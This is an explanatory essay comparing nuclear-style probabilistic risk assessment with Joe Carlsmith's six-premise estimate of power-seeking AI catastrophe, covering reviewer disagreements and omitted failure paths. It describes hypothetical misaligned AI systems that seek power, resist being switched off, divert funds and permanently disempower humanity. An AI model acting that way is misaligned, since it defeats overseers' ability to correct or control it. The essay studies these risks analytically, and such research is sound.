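# Can chained probability estimates of AI catastrophe be trusted when some paths to failure are unknown?

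## Chains, event trees and fault trees

A chained probability estimate breaks a complicated event into successive steps, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Some of the best-known estimates of AI catastrophe take this form. AI catastrophe here means that advanced AI systems kill most people or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to count, but a chain of smaller questions at least gives people something definite to argue about.

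Nuclear and space engineers faced a similar problem decades earlier. Reactor cores melt too rarely for anyone to estimate the risk from accident records, so from the 1970s engineers built models to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the events that make it up. They call this probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A chained model of AI catastrophe uses one small part of PRA, and its weaknesses are easier to see alongside the other parts.

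### The chain rule

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls this rule essential to every computation about scenarios. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Longer chains work the same way, with each new factor conditional on everything before it.

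The rule has no exceptions. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely futures, A happens in 40, B happens in half of those 40, and C happens in a quarter of the remaining 20. All three then happen in 5 of the 100 futures, which matches 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. Anyone who accepts the three inputs must accept the 5%, so any error in a chained estimate must lie in the inputs or in what people take the product to measure.

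The most common mistake with inputs is to use an event's overall probability where the calculation needs its probability given the other events. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a training text for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrate this with two cards drawn from a pack. The chance of at least one ace is 0.149, and so is the chance of at least one king. Multiplying the two gives 0.022 for drawing an ace and a king, but the true figure is 0.012, because if one card is an ace, only the other can be a king. Dependence can also make the product too low. If B always follows A, the probability of both is P(A), however small P(B) looks on its own.

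The other kind of error can occur even when every input probability is correct. The product is the probability that A, B and C all happen. It equals the probability of catastrophe only if catastrophe requires all three, which is a fact about the world that the chain rule cannot establish.

### The three questions of PRA

PRA starts from a definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). An analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely that is, and how bad the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario S, its likelihood L and its consequences X. The risk is the whole set of triplets, which the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* writes as R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}c, where c stands for "complete". On this definition, a list with scenarios missing is only part of the risk, however carefully the analyst has worked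 out the rest.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) traces the general framework for assessing risk at nuclear plants to a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer, which the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to carry out in full. The order of the steps has changed little since. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) writes that analysts first choose the bad outcomes they care about. They then list the disturbances that could lead to those outcomes, called initiating events, and draw diagrams of how each one might grow into an accident. Finally, they estimate each scenario's probability from past experience and expert judgment, and rank the scenarios.

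The result is not a forecast. Siu and colleagues compare it to a model of two fair dice, which makes 7 the most likely total, at 17%, without implying that the next throw will be a 7. They add that analysts believe the scenarios in their model are possible, but leaving one out doesn't mean they believe it is impossible. The analysts may have judged it unimportant for the decision at hand or never thought of it.

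### Event trees

An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, such as a flood at a dam, and splits wherever events could unfold in more than one way. Each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it, and the probabilities at each split add up to 1. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that sequence of events, then adds up the results for all the paths that end in the same outcome to get the probability of that outcome.

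A worked tree in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a guide to dam and levee safety, shows both operations. Floods fall into two ranges, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and in each range the dam can fail in two ways. With the guide's further split by who is exposed left aside, the failure paths are these:

| Flood range | Way of failing | Multiplication | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
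| 1 | 1 | 90% × 0.2% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 2 | 90% × 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% × 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% × 0.3% | 0.03% |
| | | Sum of the four paths | 0.35% |

An analyst who followed only the most likely path and multiplied correctly would report 0.18%, about half the true total for this tree.

A chained model is one such path. The resemblance is clearest in another tree from the same guide, for a dam that water erodes from the inside. The tree has six yes-or-no questions: whether the dam has a flaw, whether erosion starts there, whether it continues, whether it then progresses, whether attempts to stop it fail, and whether the dam breaches. Only six "yes" answers lead to a breach. The best-known chained estimate of AI catastrophe, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also has six steps. The dam engineers, however, draw a separate tree for each way they think a dam can fail, including internal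 erosion, and add the results.

The Bureau of Reclamation gives two warnings to people who fill in such trees. When they judge whether erosion would continue, they must assume that the flaw exists and that erosion has begun, even if they thought both very unlikely. They should also make sure the answer does not depend on how many branches they draw, since an analyst can always get a lower figure by adding more. In a correct calculation, splitting one step into two leaves the result unchanged because the two new probabilities multiply to the old one. But people may not make their estimates for the new steps high enough.

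### Fault trees

A fault tree works backward from the top event, the outcome whose probability the analyst wants. The analyst identifies what could cause that event, then what could lead to each of those causes, until reaching basic failures that need no further explanation. Gates join the levels. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any event directly below it does.

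AND multiplies, by the chain rule. OR adds, less the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction prevents double counting. On one throw of a die, the chance of "a 2 or an even number" is 1/6 + 1/2 − 1/6, or 1/2, because 2 is an even number. Engineers often skip the subtraction when every probability is below about 0.1, because the overlap is small and ignoring it makes the answer only slightly too high, which is the safer error. The shortcut fails for large probabilities. If two independent routes to an outcome have chances of 40% and 50%, the combined chance is 70%, but simple addition gives 90%.

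Vesely and colleagues apply the gates to a small water supply for a reactor. Two pumps stand side by side, either of which can do the job alone, and the water then passes through a single valve. The top event is "no flow of water to reactor". It happens if the valve fails closed (C), or if pump 1 fails (A) and pump 2 fails (B):

T = C or (A and B)

This line contains the system's two minimal cut sets, which are the valve by itself and the two pumps together. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. Cut sets are harder to see in a larger tree. One example in the handbook amounts to (A or B or C) and (C or (A and B)). If C happens, both brackets are true. If C does not happen, the second bracket needs A and B, which also satisfy the first. The cut sets are therefore C alone and A with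 B, so the larger tree is equivalent to the simple one. Computers do this reduction for real plants.

Suppose that the valve fails with probability 0.001 and each pump with probability 0.01, all independently. The probability that both pumps fail is then 0.0001, and the probability of the top event is just under 0.0011. Nearly all of that comes from the valve, so adding a third pump would reduce it only slightly.

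Now suppose the pumps share a power supply, so that when one has failed, the other fails one time in ten. The probability of losing both rises tenfold, to 0.001, and the probability of the top event almost doubles, to 0.002. In the lecture slides *RPRA 6. Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Apostolakis (2007) tells engineering students that they cannot in general assume that identical backup components fail independently.

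The example also explicitly ignores the pipes and treats the water source as inexhaustible. If a pipe bursts with probability 0.001, the tree needs a third cut set and the probability of the top event is again about 0.002, even though every number in the original tree is still correct. According to the handbook, fault trees are normally incomplete in this way, because the faults in them "are not exhaustive" and include only those that the analyst finds most credible.

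A fault tree's estimate is too low if it omits a cause under an OR gate, and too high if it omits a safeguard under an AND gate. Real PRAs have both kinds of omission. Apostolakis lists several things that they handle badly or not at all, including operators who make an accident worse, software failures and an organisation's safety culture. But he also observes that crews often improvise during accidents and save the situation in ways that no model includes. A chained estimate is likewise too high if it omits a step that catastrophe would require, and too low if it omits an alternative route to catastrophe.

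A full PRA uses both kinds of tree. The event tree lays out which safety systems must respond to a disturbance, and a fault tree for each system gives the probability that it fails. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, reactor analysts then estimate how often each sequence of events would damage the core and add up these estimates to get the core damage frequency. A plant has a great many of these sequences, whereas a chained model of AI catastrophe usually has only one.

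### Chance and ignorance

The probabilities in these trees can express two kinds of uncertainty. A fair die lands on each face with probability 1/6, and studying it won't tell a player what the next throw will be. If the die may be loaded, the player is also unsure whether 1/6 is the right number, and studying the die would help with that. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic, or more plainly, chance and ignorance. For a pump, the number of failures in the next hundred starts is a matter of chance, while the failure rate is a fixed quantity that the engineer doesn't know exactly. Siu and colleagues stress that where to draw the line between the two kinds is partly the modeller's choice.

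Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance. There is no record of past trials that would give the rate at which, say, developers deploy a dangerous system, so the step probabilities are degrees of belief. They can still be used, since PRA also relies on expert judgment where statistics are lacking, but it becomes important to know what the experts are ignorant of. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) distinguish three kinds of ignorance in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which the NRC uses.

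Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into the model. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the frequency of very large earthquakes as an example. These earthquakes are too rare for analysts to determine their rate from the data, so analysts use a range of possible rates instead of a single one.

Model uncertainty arises when experts have more than one defensible way to represent something and don't agree on which is best. An example from the NRC course is a pair of computer programs that simulate the melting of a reactor core. Both match the available measurements well, but they rest on different assumptions about, for example, how far solid debris can block a flow path. They can therefore give different answers about conditions that nobody has measured.

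Completeness uncertainty comes from what the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, a plant's PRA may not cover earthquakes, or may ignore the ageing of equipment because analysts have no agreed method for it. Others go unnoticed. The NRC guidance offers a remedy only for known omissions, which analysts can add to the model or show to have little effect with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. It relies on protections outside the model, such as safety margins, for the unknown ones.

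The boundary between known and unknown failure paths is not sharp, because people can identify a danger and still rate it far too low. The course's example of completeness uncertainty is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where long exposure to boric acid had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. But the course also reports that engineers at some plants had identified acid leaks and greatly underestimated how fast they would corrode the steel, because they had wrong ideas about the conditions around the leak.

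All three kinds of uncertainty affect a chained model. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about whether a step deserves, say, 40% or 60%. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the steps divide the future sensibly, or whether a yes-or-no step can represent something that comes in degrees. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether catastrophe could happen without one of the steps. Putting a range around every step and multiplying the ranges together addresses only parameter uncertainty, so the final range can be far too narrow even if the range for each step is reasonable.

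If the last step of the chain is the top event itself, the position comes down to one line:

P(top event) = P(every step happens) + P(the top event happens some other way)

The chain rule gives the first term exactly if the inputs are right, but it gives no value for the second. A product of step probabilities is therefore a good estimate of the top event's probability only if people judge each step well, assuming all the earlier steps have happened, and the second term is small compared with the first. The second condition is harder to check because the second term includes routes that nobody has listed.

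## The best-known chained estimate, step by step

Joe Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on risks from AI. He estimates the probability that, by 2070, humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives. He multiplies his probabilities for six premises and gets about 5%. He leaves out other AI disasters, such as a group of people using obedient AI systems to take control.

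### The systems the premises concern

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". A system must have all three properties to count.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith adds that it should be able to automate those tasks almost fully. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents reasonably accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings.

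AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A text generator that writes a business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it uses plans to choose its own actions. But several simple programs working together can count as one APS system, even if none of them would alone. An APS system also need not match humans at everything, and Carlsmith accepts that some APS systems would be too weak to threaten anyone.

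Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that moves its owner's money elsewhere to serve its own goal is misaligned, while one that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent. A system is "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking, if it never seeks power in a misaligned way on any input it actually receives. This is easier to achieve than full PS-alignment, which requires the same on every physically possible input.

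He focuses on power because it helps with almost any objective. A capable planner with a faulty objective would therefore tend to have a reason to acquire money, computing power or influence, and to resist being switched off. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and much of the argument depends on it.

### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's premises, each of which assumes the ones before it, are that by 2070:

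1. It will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed than to build ones that would not be, but that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will receive inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars (65%).
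5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach (95%).

The multiplication is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The running product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four and just over 5% after five, and the sixth premise hardly changes it.

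The first figure comes mainly from forecasts of AI progress, including some by Carlsmith's colleagues. The second is below 100% because collections of specialised programs might do most of the valuable work without amounting to an APS system. For the third, he expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but he is much less sure that it is difficult to build systems that only have to behave well in the situations they meet. He thinks training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expects testing to expose many faults before deployment.

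If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith thinks some developers will probably deploy dangerous systems, because developers vary widely in caution and he is pessimistic about international coordination. But he also expects smaller accidents to give warning first. He gives the fifth premise 40% because he considers it a very large step from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the loss of all human power. His estimate for the sixth leaves a small chance that the AI systems would go on to create a good future, though he says he has not thought about that premise very much.

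Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of the premises are false. He would raise it "maybe by a percentage point or two" to cover such cases, an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled. He also tries a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, to check for what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which dividing a question into more steps can push the answer down. This again gives about 5%, but he acknowledges that the check is weak, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

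The total is sensitive to the inputs. When Carlsmith enters low and high values he finds plausible for each premise, the total ranges from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varies between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that formally analyzing such uncertainty shows low-risk worlds to be more likely than people had believed.

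### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that put his overall estimate above 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. He explained the change a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023).

He had given a 65% chance to APS systems being feasible by 2070 and a 5% chance to catastrophe. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems become feasible, which implied he would then be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. But when he pictured possibly billions of machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than those figures implied.

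Carlsmith had compared the product with a direct judgement about part of the same question, found that they disagreed, and trusted the direct judgement more. He had not found any single premise to be wrong. He calls the choice "a judgment call", and a reader could reasonably trust the product instead. Carlsmith compares the problem to a fear of flying, where a nervous passenger's estimate of the danger rises on boarding and should be ignored.

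The essay also gives a rule for checking whether a person's estimates are consistent over time. Someone who gives an event a 5% probability should think there is at most a 50% chance that evidence will ever raise their estimate to 10%, because otherwise their average expected future estimate would be above 5%. Carlsmith had more than doubled his figure soon after publishing it. He doubts that he had received enough new evidence to justify the change, and allows that the original number may have been wrong.

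### What the 80% refers to

People often argue about a shortened version of a premise. In one online discussion, a critic objected that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Others replied that the premise is narrower. It requires *strong incentives*, which is more than somebody trying, and it concerns APS systems, which must have advanced capability and strategic awareness as well as being agentic. The critic accepted the correction.

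The premise remained hard to settle even after that. One participant proposed counting more than $1 billion of spending a year as a strong incentive, and thought spending had already passed that level. Another still put the premise at 90% to 95%, because some other design might be more competitive by the time developers can build true APS systems.

Carlsmith's definition of an incentive covers by-products. If people want tables, and flammable ones are the cheapest to make, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to burn. In the same way, there are incentives to build APS systems if making AI useful also makes it strategically aware. But he never says how strong an incentive must be to count as "strong", so two people can agree about the world and still give different probabilities.

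This dispute has little effect on the final estimate. Changing only the second premise, from 80% to 100%, raises the product from 5.1% to 6.4%. A similar disagreement about the third or fifth premise could matter far more, because people's estimates for those differ much more widely.

### Where reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and twelve of them made their reviews public. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Their answers show where people disagree, but the median deserves little weight because the reviewers were not a random sample of experts.

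Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions, to forecast the same premises. They first answered separately, then discussed the questions as a group and updated their forecasts. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final answers.

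The table lists those medians alongside Carlsmith's figures and the answers of six reviewers: the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
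| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

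The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who regrouped the premises into three. He objects that survival, not catastrophe, needs many things to go right. Lifland similarly argues that the report should ask how humanity could reach a safe state.

Most of the extreme spread comes from the third and fifth premises, on the difficulty of alignment and on disempowerment. Thorstad's product is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. The third premise accounts for a factor of 400 and the fifth for a factor of 80, which leaves a factor of only about 7 for the other four together. Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. His review asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes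 a version of the idea strong enough to support the case for catastrophe.

Moderate differences on individual premises can also multiply into a large one. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo never differ by more than a factor of five on any premise, but the product of Kokotajlo's estimates is more than a hundred times Garfinkel's.

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. After the fourth premise, their product is about 10%, against his 14%, so both see a real chance that misaligned AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage. But the superforecasters give only 5% to the fifth premise, which lowers their product to 0.5%, a tenth of his. The main disagreement is therefore about whether people could still regain control after a disaster on that scale.

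The sixth premise widens the gap, because the superforecasters put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 40%, while Carlsmith puts it at 95%. He regards this as largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record gives little reason to defer. One reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave the premise a probability far below 0.1%, possibly after misreading it.

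Some of the overall estimates do not match the product of the estimates for each premise. The superforecasters' overall answer was 1%, five times the product of their medians. This can happen even if every forecaster is consistent, because the median for one premise may come from a different person than the median for the next. Kokotajlo's mismatch is between his own answers. His six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, which fits his stated worry that dividing the question into stages makes the total too low.

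Carlsmith changed his mind only a little in response to the superforecasters. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how much their track records show about their accuracy on questions decades away, and had already taken into account that other thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### Setting the first two premises to 1

A chained estimate goes out of date as its early steps come true. If the first two premises are now certain, Carlsmith's remaining figures give:

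0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

That is about 10%, nearly twice the original product.

By late 2026 the first premise is close to settled. Leading AI systems work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Carlsmith's informal test for strategic awareness is whether a system can answer questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and current models can discuss that fluently. The definition also requires that systems can almost fully automate a field that brings real power, and that they use what they know about power when they plan. It is doubtful whether current systems meet either requirement.

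The second premise is also nearly settled. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, and more than a billion people use it. Developers are building agents because agents are useful, which was the main reason Carlsmith expected them to. A strict reader could still argue that a different design might do the same work without strategic awareness, but using 95% for each of the two premises instead of 100% only lowers the product to 8.9%.

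In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 52% chance that the first two premises were both true, and 52% of 9.9% is the original 5.1%. His estimate already included a roughly even chance of nearly doubling in this way, so the increase does not mean that alignment has turned out to be harder than he thought. The increase is also separate from his own revision to above 10%, which he made years earlier for another reason. If that revised total had been exactly 10%, with the first two premises still at 52%, learning that both were true would raise it to about 19%.

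Other people's estimates change by very different amounts. Wallace's rises from 2% to about 21%, because his original estimate was low almost entirely due to the 10% he gave the first premise. The anonymous engineer's rises from 2% to only 5%. The superforecasters' product rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, because they already expected both premises to come true.

All of these recalculations keep the old figures for the last four premises, which is questionable. Carlsmith chose his 40% for the third premise with the whole period to 2070 in mind, and noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, developers will have had far less time to prepare, and there will be decades left before 2070 in which something could go wrong. Researchers can also now study systems much closer to the ones he had to imagine, and what they learn could move the figure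 in either direction. His 2021 judgements therefore imply 10% if the first two premises are true, but a fresh estimate would need new figures for the other four.

### The case for dividing the question

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070, but that large-scale failures were almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer thought nearly the opposite. Their step-by-step estimates show this disagreement, which a survey of totals alone would have missed. They also show that faster AI progress should alarm Wallace much more than the engineer.

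Numbers show disagreements that words can hide. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities rather than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". Garfinkel's 0.4% and Lifland's 30% could both be called a significant risk of human disempowerment, although the second is 75 times the first.

Dividing the question can also make people notice how much has to happen. A vivid story about AI taking over may seem likely as a whole even though it depends on several uncertain events. Someone who gives 80% to each of six premises considers each one likely, but the product is only 26%. Carlsmith makes this point in defence of his method. Using fewer premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions an argument depends on, and some events do depend on many.

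The steps also suggest which evidence could narrow the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'. Better forecasts of when APS systems will arrive would hardly narrow it, but evidence about whether governments and companies could contain AI systems that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage might narrow it a great deal.

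## Paths the chain leaves out

How much the total probability of catastrophe exceeds Carlsmith's lower bound of 5% depends on how likely catastrophe is when one of his premises is false. We can't learn this by estimating his six probabilities more carefully.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Carlsmith's first five premises describe what happens, and the sixth adds that the result would be an existential catastrophe. All possible futures therefore divide into those where the first five premises are true and those where at least one is false:

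P(catastrophe) = P(all five true) × P(catastrophe given all five true) + P(at least one false) × P(catastrophe given at least one false)

On his figures, all five are true with probability 5.4%, and catastrophe then follows with probability 95%. At least one is false in the other 94.6% of futures. If x is the chance of catastrophe in those futures, then:

P(catastrophe) = 0.054 × 0.95 + 0.946 × x = 0.051 + 0.946x

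Since x cannot be negative, the total is at least 5.1%. If x is 5.4%, the second term is also 5.1%, and the total doubles to 10.2%.

This bound holds only for someone who accepts Carlsmith's probabilities. A person who thinks they are too high, as the superforecasters do for the fifth premise, can put the total well below 5% without contradiction. Although adding a missing route can only raise an estimate, correcting a step can raise or lower it.

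The same figures give the probability that the chain first breaks at each premise, and how likely catastrophe would have to be in those futures to double the total without help from the others:

| First premise to fail | Probability | Chance of catastrophe that would double the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 35.0% | 15% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 13.0% | 40% |
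| 3. Alignment is much harder | 31.2% | 16% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 7.3% | 71% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 8.1% | 63% |
| None of the five | 5.4% | |

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make a similar split in *Probing the Improbable* for calculations that might contain a mistake. They imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They add that the correction hardly matters for moderate estimates, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

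The neglected possibility is small in their example because most careful arguments are sound, but it can be large in a chained model. Carlsmith's own estimates imply a 94.6% probability that at least one of his premises is false, so the neglected possibility is that likely even if he has made no mistake. The lower the product, the more probability falls on futures the chain doesn't examine. Thorstad's product is about one in five million, so even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe by other routes would make his total about six times as large.

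### Necessary and optional premises

A premise is necessary if the catastrophe cannot happen without it, and optional if it only makes the catastrophe more likely. The two are easy to confuse. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an introductory article, says all six of Carlsmith's conditions must be true for catastrophe to occur, but Carlsmith denies this in his report.

Carlsmith gives examples of power-seeking catastrophes that could happen even if one of his premises were false. Researchers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second premise. Someone might accidentally release a misaligned system that was not attractive to deploy, contrary to the third. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might still seek power, so catastrophe would not require the first.

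Carlsmith thinks the other premises are hard to avoid. In his replies, which Soares published with *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that almost any story of such a catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity. He also considers the first premise close to necessary, because the argument for expecting power-seeking depends on systems that can plan and that understand power. His case is convincing for the fourth and fifth premises, largely because of how he defines the event. It is hard to see how AI systems could permanently take power from everyone and do less than a trillion dollars of damage.

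That leaves the second and third premises. In 44% of futures, the first premise holds but the second or third fails. A 12% chance of catastrophe in those futures would double the chain's total estimate. Carlsmith adds one or two percentage points for missing scenarios, which would correspond to a chance of about 2% to 5% in those futures.

The second premise is nearly settled by late 2026, which makes the third the main concern. Catastrophe can happen without the third premise more easily than it seems, because the premise requires aligned systems to be *much* harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive. If they are only somewhat harder to build, the premise is false, but a hurried developer might still release a dangerous system. The premise is also false if alignment is easy, and Carlsmith allows even for a world where it is easy "but we mess up anyway". If the first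 two premises are true, his figures give a 60% chance that the third is false. A 16% chance of catastrophe in that case would double the updated total of 10%.

An analyst can replace premises that catastrophe doesn't require with a broader one that it does. For example, "deployed AI systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways" could replace the second, third and fourth premises. The chain would then cover deployment through accidental release or scientific curiosity. But the new premise needs a higher probability than the 21% product of the three it replaces, because it is true in more futures. The analyst also has to reconsider the fifth premise, since power-seeking that begins by accident may be easier or harder to stop.

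Broad premises can also cover unknown routes. Carlsmith's fifth premise includes any means AI systems might use to disempower humanity, and he told Soares that "things we can't think of right now" might be the largest group of dangerous means. Those belong in the 40% he gives the premise, so someone who has allowed for them there would count them twice by adding them as a separate route.

### Disasters outside the definition

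Some AI disasters are missing from the product because Carlsmith never meant to include them. Besides the misuse of obedient AI, his report leaves out misalignment that causes an existential catastrophe without power-seeking. A war that AI helped to start could also fall outside the definition. A gradual loss of human influence could too, if people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better or more cheaply, until people can no longer take those decisions back. If the machines never seek power, the fourth premise is false even if the outcome is catastrophic.

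Carlsmith estimated only the chance of power-seeking catastrophe, so these disasters are a reason not to quote his estimate as the chance of AI catastrophe in general, but they don't make it wrong. Accidental release of a power-seeking system is different, because it leads to the event whose probability he was estimating.

Lifland's six probabilities multiply to 30%, but he would predict about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not it fits the premises. This implies a roughly 7% to 15% chance of catastrophe if one of his first five premises is false. Carlsmith considers such futures much more likely than Lifland does, so applying the same chance to them would raise his total from 5% to between 12% and 19%. This is not a correction to Carlsmith's estimate, because the futures in which a premise fails are not alike for the two men, but it illustrates how much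 more an omitted path can matter when the product is low.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers argued over the same gap in the 1970s. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a seven-person group to review the Reactor Safety Study. The group included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. Its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), has a short chapter on completeness.

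A reactor may have billions of possible sequences of failures, and nobody claims to analyse them all, so no such study can be complete in the mathematical sense. In the chapter, Lewis and colleagues instead judge completeness by whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. They call an omission significant if it changes the overall risk by a factor of two or more. By that standard, Carlsmith's chain has a significant omission if x is at least 5.4%.

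The group considered several ways the Reactor Safety Study might have missed that much. One was that an accident could combine failures from several event trees. But the study had identified some important accidents of this type, and a tree that connects other trees looks like any other once an analyst has drawn it. The method could therefore represent such accidents, and the doubt was whether the analysts had been wise enough to find them.

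Another worry was that the analysts had discarded sequences that were individually improbable but numerous enough to matter together. The study team maintained that the discarded sequences added little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt this, but had not checked it independently. They were less willing to accept the study's conclusion that some whole classes of initiating event, such as fires and earthquakes, contributed almost nothing to the risk.

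The members could not agree on whether a reactor was too complex for anyone to estimate its overall risk with enough confidence to be useful. Analysts had recalculated several accident sequences since the study came out, but nobody had shown that a new one would double or triple the risk. Commercial reactors had also run for a combined several hundred years without a core melt. If the study had overlooked major accidents, milder events that could have led to them might have begun to appear. The only possible example anyone had recognised was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

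Some members concluded that unidentified sequences might add a little to the risk, or multiply it by a small factor, but would not make it ten times as large. Some also admitted to "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that anyone could be so confident about the combined probability of many known and unknown accidents.

The absence of core melts was weak evidence for the more confident view. The study's estimate was less than a hundred times below the upper limit inferred from experience, so the true risk could have been ten times the estimate and still been consistent with a record of no melts. The lack of warning events was better evidence, but it depended on people recognising such events as warnings.

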